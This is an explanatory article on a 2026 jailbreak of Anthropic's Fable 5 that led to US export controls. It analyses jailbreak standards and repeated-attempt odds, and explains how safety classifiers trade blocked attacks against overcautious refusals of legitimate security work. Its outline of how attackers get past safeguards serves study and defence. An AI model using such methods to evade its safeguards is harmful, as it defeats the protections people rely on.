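# Can frontier language models be made unhackable? Jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and what governments ask for

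## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and the terms it turned on

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models from Anthropic. Officials had learned of a way around the protections meant to keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic took both models offline for all customers the same night, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one gap in those protections mattered, and about what a company must do before it may restore access to such a model.

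Press coverage soon used the word "unhackable" to describe what the government wanted. For a language model, the word could refer to several kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its protections should prevent. In prompt injection, someone other than the user puts an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. The June 2026 order followed a report of a jailbreak.

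### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are large language models. Developers train such a model on enormous quantities of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly and often expertly, including an unanswered question or a faulty program. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Anthropic does not give them out. Customers instead send a prompt (the request plus any accompanying documents or code) and get text back.

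When Anthropic launched the pair on 9 June, it said they were the same underlying model. They differed in their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, which officials and reporters mostly call guardrails. One such measure is safety training, which is further training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Fable 5 also had safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block what looks harmful. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged something, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified of the switch. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

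Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives vetted companies and infrastructure providers a strong model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

This arrangement explains why a jailbreak of Fable 5 could alarm people who would not have worried about a jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic had spent the spring saying publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and then it released one as Fable 5. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the model's hacking skills, and someone who got past all of them would have had something close to Mythos 5.

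Anthropic's defence rested on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. At launch the company reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, had made progress towards one during brief initial testing. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

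### From the launch to the letter

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic had challenged the label in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction based on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved, describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, and so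 before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

The two sides also disagreed about procedure. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. Officials later complained that Anthropic had launched without waiting for the new review body to be set up. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the 9 June launch date several times and the government had not objected.

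The jailbreak report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 in its first days found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials on an unrelated subject. By Herrera and Nolan's account, he brought up the finding, the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

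Some details of Amazon's warning remain unsettled. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nobody has established whether Amazon ran its tests unprompted or because the government had asked for feedback on the model. Most accounts date Jassy's warning to Thursday, but Sy and Hudgins, in a PBS broadcast, date it to Friday. Amazon does not discuss such conversations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, is the only official to have addressed the matter on the record. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns (S&P Global, 2026).

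The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. In the administration's account, officials spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which follows Politico's reporting, puts the effort at about 24 hours and lists Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those involved. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In Anthropic's account, which an unnamed source gave to Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had received no earlier warning.

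Both accounts come from interested parties, mostly unnamed. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the formal letter, and Herrera and Nolan describe many calls in that time, so officials could have set a 90-minute deadline and then pleaded for hours. The accounts do contradict each other on whether the government had already asked Anthropic to pull the model that morning, before the 1 p.m. call.

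Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and that the safeguards as a whole still worked. Officials thought Amazon's findings were enough to show a national security problem, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, whose account also relies on Politico's reporting. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) classes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not need to issue a new rule or, as Kessler confirmed to the committee, get formal sign-off from other departments. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the Mythos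 and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. US export law counts giving a foreigner access inside the United States as a "deemed" export, so the restriction also covered foreign customers in America and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Lutnick gave a broader reason than a jailbreak. He wrote in his letter of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the letter contained no specifics, and said it understood the cause to be a jailbreak. The two accounts are consistent if the letter expressed a general fear of diversion without giving details.

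The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American citizens. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported a further motive for the order, which was that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. The outlets that repeated the story disagree about what kind of access was suspected. Nolan writes that the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon found, while Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that it was suspected of gaining access to Mythos and might copy the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Nolan adds that the evidence for the suspicion was unclear, so few conclusions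 can be drawn from it.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Most of what the public knows about the contents of the Amazon report comes from Anthropic or from people to whom Anthropic showed it, but the accounts are fairly consistent in outline. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security staff routinely write such code, called a proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real and to test the repair, but it is also the first thing an attacker would want. Finding and demonstrating flaws is the standard example of a dual-use task, meaning one that serves both defence and attack.

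Anthropic's description changed somewhat over time. On 12 June it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It mentioned the exploit code only in its longer account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). People familiar with Amazon's concerns had told Axios, for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that proofs of concept were the main worry. Anthropic's first public account therefore left out the part that troubled Amazon most, though Anthropic may have judged that part trivial.

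After the order, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other, weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried succeeded at the exploit demonstration, and it named eight, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had provided no uplift, meaning that it didn't let an attacker do anything that other available tools didn't already allow.

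In Anthropic's terms, the technique had unlocked only requests in the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. On that reading, Amazon had got Fable 5 to do something it was supposed to refuse, but the refusal would have been overcautious.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, so outside support for it matters. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, another security executive, had spoken with the technical staff involved and also thought the findings were not particular to Anthropic's models. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that many experts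 who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. More than 100 security specialists and executives, including Stamos and Moussouris, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls.

The retests are good evidence that other models could produce what Amazon got out of Fable 5. They don't show whether a more ambitious user could have used the same technique to draw out abilities that the weaker models lack. Anthropic says the technique exposed none. The administration was concerned with the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, Haiku 4.5's ability to write the same exploit doesn't show that Fable 5 is safe, because Fable 5 may have more dangerous abilities that Haiku 4.5 lacks.

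### Who asked for what

The word "unhackable" comes from The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which says tough talks lie ahead if the government insists that frontier models be unhackable before they ship abroad. The site quotes no official using the word.

Unnamed officials came closest to such a demand when they told WIRED, in a story published on 17 June, that it must not be possible to circumvent Fable 5's guardrails. Herrera and Nolan repeated this the next day, attributing it to "press accounts". They added that many AI security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way, with no known technical fix.

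On 18 June, *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, a Chinese-language report by 张 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gave a fuller account of the officials' position. Anthropic would have to resolve the gap in its safeguards and stop arguing that the government had exaggerated the risk if it wanted to release Fable 5 again. The NSA had concluded that users could get around the guardrails that blocked access to Mythos's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Officials also wanted Anthropic to test all its frontier models continually for jailbreaks and report the results. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had indicated that they lacked the staff to track down every jailbreak in every model on the market.

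These demands are in tension. A standing duty to look for and report jailbreaks makes sense only if there will be more to find, so an official who expected guardrails that nobody could ever get around would not need it. The Wallstreetcn report does use the phrase "zero jailbreaks", but as the reporter's description of the government's aim, and it does not attribute the phrase to a named official.

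David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the administration's AI czar, asked for much less in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. The government had then acted "reluctantly", by his account, and hoped to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Sacks presented this as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand, and he had been publicly attacking Anthropic since the previous autumn. Still, his post is the clearest statement of the demand from a named person, and it concerns a single jailbreak.

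A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a similar account, saying the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic answered in its statement of 12 June that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying such a standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. For the first few days the two sides were partly arguing about different demands, since Anthropic was objecting to a general rule that any jailbreak is disqualifying, while Sacks had described an instruction to repair one known fault.

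### The terms on which the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, with Lutnick joining by phone from the G7 summit in France, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Commerce was willing to let Fable 5 return for consumers, on conditions. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in force. On Thursday Politico reported that a deal was in the making that would include a joint method for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

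Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. On 26 June the government approved its return to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This sequence makes sense if the concern was who could reach the model's abilities.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

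The technical part of the settlement was one new classifier. Anthropic, working with the government, trained it to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable 5 may give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

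The 99% is Anthropic's own figure for one technique, and the company did not publish the number of trials behind it. On its own, the new classifier made that technique much harder to use but did not block it completely. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who triggers the classifier a hundred times in a row gives the company many chances to notice. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, which layers several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them.

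The filter did not change what the model can do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The filter detects the request and diverts it, but a filter tuned to a known technique does nothing against techniques that nobody has found yet. Anthropic repeated, in the post announcing the end of the controls, that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it expected people to find more jailbreaks in its own models.

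CAISI examined the safeguards from before the order as well as the new ones. Its judgement became public through Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards "are extraordinarily strong". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a more general statement from Lutnick, that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

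The rest of the settlement consisted of promises. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic says it will also give government partners expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It will set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

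These terms are close to what Sacks had asked for earlier, plus the continual testing and reporting described in the Wallstreetcn account. The published terms do not require guardrails that nobody can circumvent. Anthropic could not have promised such guardrails without contradicting its own post, which was already public when the government let the model back on the market.

The power used to issue the order remained in place. In July, a member of the House committee asked what would make the next company come forward, given that the scheme of 2 June is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

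## What "unhackable" could mean for a language model

"Unhackable" could mean at least five different standards for a language model. The Decoder suggested that the government might be asking for the impossible, which is probably true of the strictest standard. The mildest is achievable, and some models meet it without any safeguards.

Some notation helps distinguish the five definitions. Let x be everything the model reads in a session: the request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Let M(x) be the model's output. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same x can lead to different outputs, and the definitions need probabilities. Let H be the set of prohibited outputs. Deciding what belongs in H is the hardest part, but suppose for now that someone has done it.

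### Five standards, from strict to mild

Perfect resistance means that no input produces a prohibited output, or Pr[M(x) ∈ H] = 0 for every x. The officials who told WIRED that it must not be possible to circumvent Fable 5's guardrails were asking for this, if they meant it literally. Testing can refute a claim of perfect resistance with a single successful attack but can never confirm it, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has written yet. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. A model that refused every request would have perfect resistance, so the standard is only interesting for a model that people can still use.

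Resistance up to a budget means that any attacker with at most t hours, c dollars and skill level s has a zero or negligible chance of ever getting an output in H. Testers already rate safes this way, by how many minutes they hold out against a stated set of tools. The owner only wants the safe to hold until a guard comes by. Anthropic's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch follows the same logic. Testers of frontier models have also begun to report how long a jailbreak took them.

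The comparison with safes is imperfect because a burglar has to break into each safe separately, while anyone can copy a jailbreak that somebody else spent months finding. A budget standard therefore has to state whether the budget is for discovering a jailbreak or for using one already in circulation.

A cap on the success rate means that each attempt succeeds with probability at most e, so that Pr[M(x) ∈ H] ≤ e for every x. The cap has to hold even for the worst input anyone can find, which makes it much stronger than a limit on the measured success rate, usually an average over many test inputs. Suppose one of 10,000 test inputs works nine times in ten and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.009%, but an attacker who knows the one working input succeeds 90% of the time.

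A universal jailbreak is a method rather than a single input. Let Q be a class of harmful requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, and let j be a method that turns any request q into an input j(q). The method is universal if M(j(q)) falls in H for most q in Q. A model meets the standard of having no universal jailbreak if no such j exists. The standard depends on how broad Q is and how many requests count as "most", and honest testers could choose these differently.

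Anthropic made a weaker claim than this in June, that thousands of hours of testing had not turned up a universal jailbreak. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) argued that the results of "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a computer system as a test, depend heavily on who is on the team. If they fail, he wrote, one can conclude only that the state of the system's security is unknown. That seems a little too severe. Thousands of fruitless hours can't show that no universal jailbreak exists, but they do make it less likely that a similar team will succeed in a week. They therefore support a claim about budgets, though the progress UK AISI made in brief testing counts against even that.

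The mildest standard allows attacks to succeed as long as none of them gives uplift. This means that adding the model to the tools an attacker could get anyway must not increase the most harm that attacker could do, whoever they are. Companies are now drafting severity scales that give rough scores to this increase. Whether a model meets the standard depends partly on other companies' products. If a rival releases an equally able model with no safeguards, a jailbreak that used to give uplift no longer does, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. A weak model also meets the standard without safeguards, because it adds little to what attackers can already do.

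### Three cases

Simple cases with specific numbers show where the standards differ. Suppose the budget is one person of ordinary skill with a week and $1,000, and e is 0.01%.

- The code review: a user asks the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The developer meant to block such requests, but the model complies nearly every time. It finds a few minor flaws that other public models find too. This is roughly Amazon's finding as Anthropic described it.
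- The expert team: a well-funded group works for six months and finds a method that opens up all of the model's hacking skills, which no other public tool can match. From then on the method works reliably.
- The repeated question: one person sends the same forbidden question again and again by script. The 7,000th attempt brings an answer, and it contains something dangerous that no other tool would have supplied. At five cents a request, the whole effort has cost $350.

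| Standard | Code review | Expert team | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect resistance | fails | fails | fails |
| Resistance up to the budget | fails | holds | fails |
| Success rate of at most 0.01% | fails | fails | holds |
| No universal jailbreak | holds | fails | holds |
| No uplift | holds | fails | fails |

Each row sets a different standard, and the order "from strict to mild" is only rough. Perfect resistance implies all the others, but below it a model can meet a supposedly stricter standard and fail a milder one. The repeated question shows this for the two mildest standards, because even a very narrow jailbreak can give real uplift if the one thing it unlocks is harmful enough.

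Some of the verdicts are fragile. The budget standard holds against the expert team only while the team keeps its method secret. If the team posts it online, a teenager with no budget can use it. The cap on the success rate holds in the case of the repeated question because a model that gives way exactly 0.01% of the time has about a 50% chance of giving way at least once in 7,000 attempts. The success therefore doesn't show that the developer missed the target, but the resulting attack could still harm someone.

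The code review fails the three stricter standards and passes the two milder ones. This is why Anthropic could say in June that the safeguards had worked and officials could say that they had failed, with neither side wrong about the facts. David Sacks's demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak it knew about or withdraw the model fits none of the five standards, because it concerns what a company does after a failure. A company could meet that demand with a model that was often jailbroken, if it fixed the failures quickly enough.

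### Why a small success rate is not enough

Suppose that each attempt has a probability e of 1 in 10,000 of succeeding, and that attackers make n independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − e)^n. That is about 10% for 1,000 attempts, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. The figure for 10,000 attempts matches the one for a hundred attempts at Fable 5's new classifier because, for small e, the result depends almost entirely on n × e, which is 1 in both cases.

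Ten thousand attempts is not a lot for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If one in every 10,000 users tries once, 100 million users will make 10,000 attempts. To keep the chance of any success below 1% across those attempts, a developer would need to reduce e, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to about one in a million.

If attempts aren't independent, these figures can be too high or too low. Attackers learn from which refusals were firm and which were hesitant, and they share what they learn. An input that has worked once will probably work again. If an attacker's chance of success per attempt increases tenfold after the first 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success within 10,000 rises from 63% to 99.99%.

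But a filter that blocks an input once will usually block it again, so much repetition is wasted. Developers also ban accounts. If a developer closes each account after 20 flagged attempts, an attacker has about a 0.2% chance of success per account and needs 500 accounts to make 10,000 attempts. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on obstacles like these. It began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks, and admitted that the change had done it some harm with customers.

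So a figure for e means little unless we know how many attempts an attacker can make. Once we specify that number, the cap on the success rate is more or less the same as the budget standard.

### What a proof establishes for ordinary software

For some ordinary software, engineers can write a formal proof, which gives a stronger guarantee than a probability. The proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that the program behaves in a specified way on every input, including those no tester would think of.

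The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler, and seL4's developers also showed that the specification implies the security properties they wanted.

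seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind all of this. For the ARM version, about 340 lines of handwritten assembly and about 1,200 lines of startup code have to be correct. The hardware has to behave as the proofs assume, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing channels, through which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers conclude that even with a mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". Still, someone who distrusts seL4 has a short list of assumptions to examine rather than the whole program.

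Such proofs were too expensive for most projects for a long time, but that has changed. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof and reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs. Nobody has to trust Claude for these proofs to be reliable. The computer scientist Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model's hallucinations don't matter when it writes a proof, because a small, separately verified checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

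These guarantees are also limited. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points at which a test program calls into one of the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantees don't cover whether the library computes the right answer.

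A proof is only as good as the statement it proves. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example from a benchmark of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language. The researchers gave the systems a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) One system translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable, and a proof checker would accept the proof. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and checking that it expresses what people want. The example is valid even though they work for a firm that sells verification and so have an interest in saying that this work takes expertise.

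### Nobody can write down "harmful answer"

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, reminded enthusiasts of formal methods that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". For the 123 libraries, specifying that property took little work. Programmers had already written fuzz tests, which feed a library many odd inputs and check for crashes, and Anthropic's project converted those tests into formal statements automatically. A crash is an event in a machine that another program can detect.

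The corresponding statement for a language model would be that for every input, the output isn't harmful. "Harmful" is hard to define in a way that can be checked. It is easy to check an output against a list of forbidden passages, but a model can express the same content in other words or another language. A definition by effect, such as "text that helps someone break into a computer", is closer to what people mean. But whether a text helps depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they plan to do, and a checker that sees only the text doesn't have this information.

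Amazon's finding illustrates this, because a request to find and fix the flaws in code reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way. If she is right, the model's answer to the code review doesn't belong in H, and a perfectly resistant model could still give it. The answer does belong in H if the officials were right, and the two sides would have to settle this before any proof could begin.

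A developer could avoid the problem by defining a harmful answer as one that a particular classifier flags. Never giving a harmful answer would then be a precise property, and easy to guarantee by blocking everything the classifier flags. But the theorem would be valid but useless, a bit like the one about 3^x, because it wouldn't show whether the classifier flags the right things, which was the original question.

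Even a good definition for single answers would miss cases where several answers are harmless individually but harmful together. Developers have written policies on what their models may help with, but applying them takes judgement, which a proof checker lacks. Some theorists have proved limits on what any filter could catch, however well its target is defined.

### Three requirements from 1972

Even if nobody can prove a model's safeguards correct, one can still ask whether they are structured correctly. Anderson and a panel of specialists worked on a similar problem for the Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The system now had to guard against malicious users with legitimate access as well as outsiders breaking in. Those users were much like paying customers of Fable 5 with bad intentions.

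The panel proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the system didn't always invoke it. The operating system itself, if counted as the mechanism, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. It also failed the tampering requirement, because people had already broken into it several times.

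Of the requirements for a security check, a language model's safeguards best meet the one that they always be invoked. As long as Anthropic runs Fable 5 on its own servers, it can send every request and every answer through the classifiers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without them. Anthropic also leaves the cybersecurity classifiers off for members of Project Glasswing, who use Mythos 5. Anderson's rule was that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements. He was thinking of software, but the rule also applies to organisations, which makes the dispute over the 50 or so that Anthropic added to the Mythos list seem more important.

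The classifiers are better protected against tampering than the safety training is. A user can't alter a classifier that sits on Anthropic's servers, but the user writes the text it classifies and can keep rewording it. With safety training, the same network that would produce the harmful answer also produces the refusal, and it does so while processing the attacker's text. Anderson's design depends on a separation between the program under suspicion and the mechanism that checks it, and there is no such separation inside a language model.

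Frontier models are far too large to meet the size requirement for now. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, and by Tolmach and Klaus's account, verifying it took experts years. A frontier model has many billions of weights, which no person wrote and which don't divide into parts with specified functions. Classifiers are smaller, but they are still neural networks, and shrinking them further wouldn't define which answers are correct. Anderson's mechanism looked up each user's permissions for files and programs in a table that someone in authority had filled in beforehand, so "correct" had a definite meaning. A language model generates its answers on request, so nobody can label them in advance.

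The gate that decides which customer reaches which model is one part of the arrangement around Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that does fit Anderson's 1972 design. Engineers could specify, and perhaps even prove, that no account outside the approved list ever reaches Mythos 5, because that is a statement about accounts and permissions. But the design also assumes that the system knows for certain who each user is, and in June Anthropic couldn't tell its American customers from its foreign ones.

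## How safety classifiers work, and why they also block harmless requests

Nobody can prove that a frontier model's safeguards are correct, so developers layer several imperfect ones. Anthropic names four kinds for Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls determine who can use which model. Safety training affects what the model writes. Classifiers run during the conversation and can stop it. In offline monitoring, the company later searches stored conversations for misuse that a single exchange wouldn't reveal.

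A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did in June. Honest users are most likely to notice this layer of defense because it often blocks harmless requests.

### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier reads a text and produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be harmful. It learns to do this from examples. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold, which the developer chooses by judging whether it is worse to block harmless text or to let harmful text through.

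*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a system. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permitted explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model produced it, revising its score at each token (a word or part of a word) so that the system could stop an answer partway through.

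The researchers first set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

Their first prototype prioritized robustness above all else and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for any company to sell it. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It still blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The later version had better training data as well as new thresholds, so the thresholds don't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers extended the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the false alarm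 rate was about 1.74%.

### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

Because attacks are rare, a classifier with error rates of only 1% can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.1% of the blocked requests are malicious.

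The classifier in this example is good, but harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more mistaken blocks than there are attackers. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more malicious requests through. The table shows results, also invented, for three thresholds on the same classifier.

| Threshold | Malicious requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per malicious caught |
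|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 500 | about 8 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10,000 | about 110 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100,000 | about 1,010 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches nine more malicious requests and blocks 90,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 harmless requests for each additional malicious one. A developer could reasonably accept that ratio if the attacker wanted help shutting down a hospital's computers, but not if the attacker wanted help with a clumsy phishing email.

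False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. With an average of 1%, a chemist could still have harmless requests blocked every day, even if a novelist never does.

Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive, as Anthropic does by passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the high rate of fallbacks at launch, arguing that the practical alternative was to use Opus for every request. He still wanted Anthropic to get the rate down to 1% and then 0.1%. His defence works for most customers, but less well for security professionals, because the classifiers divert the requests that make up their main work.

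### Cheaper classifiers, and slightly fewer refusals

Classifiers also take computing power. Running the model with the 2025 system took 23.7% more, because other language models had to read every input and output.

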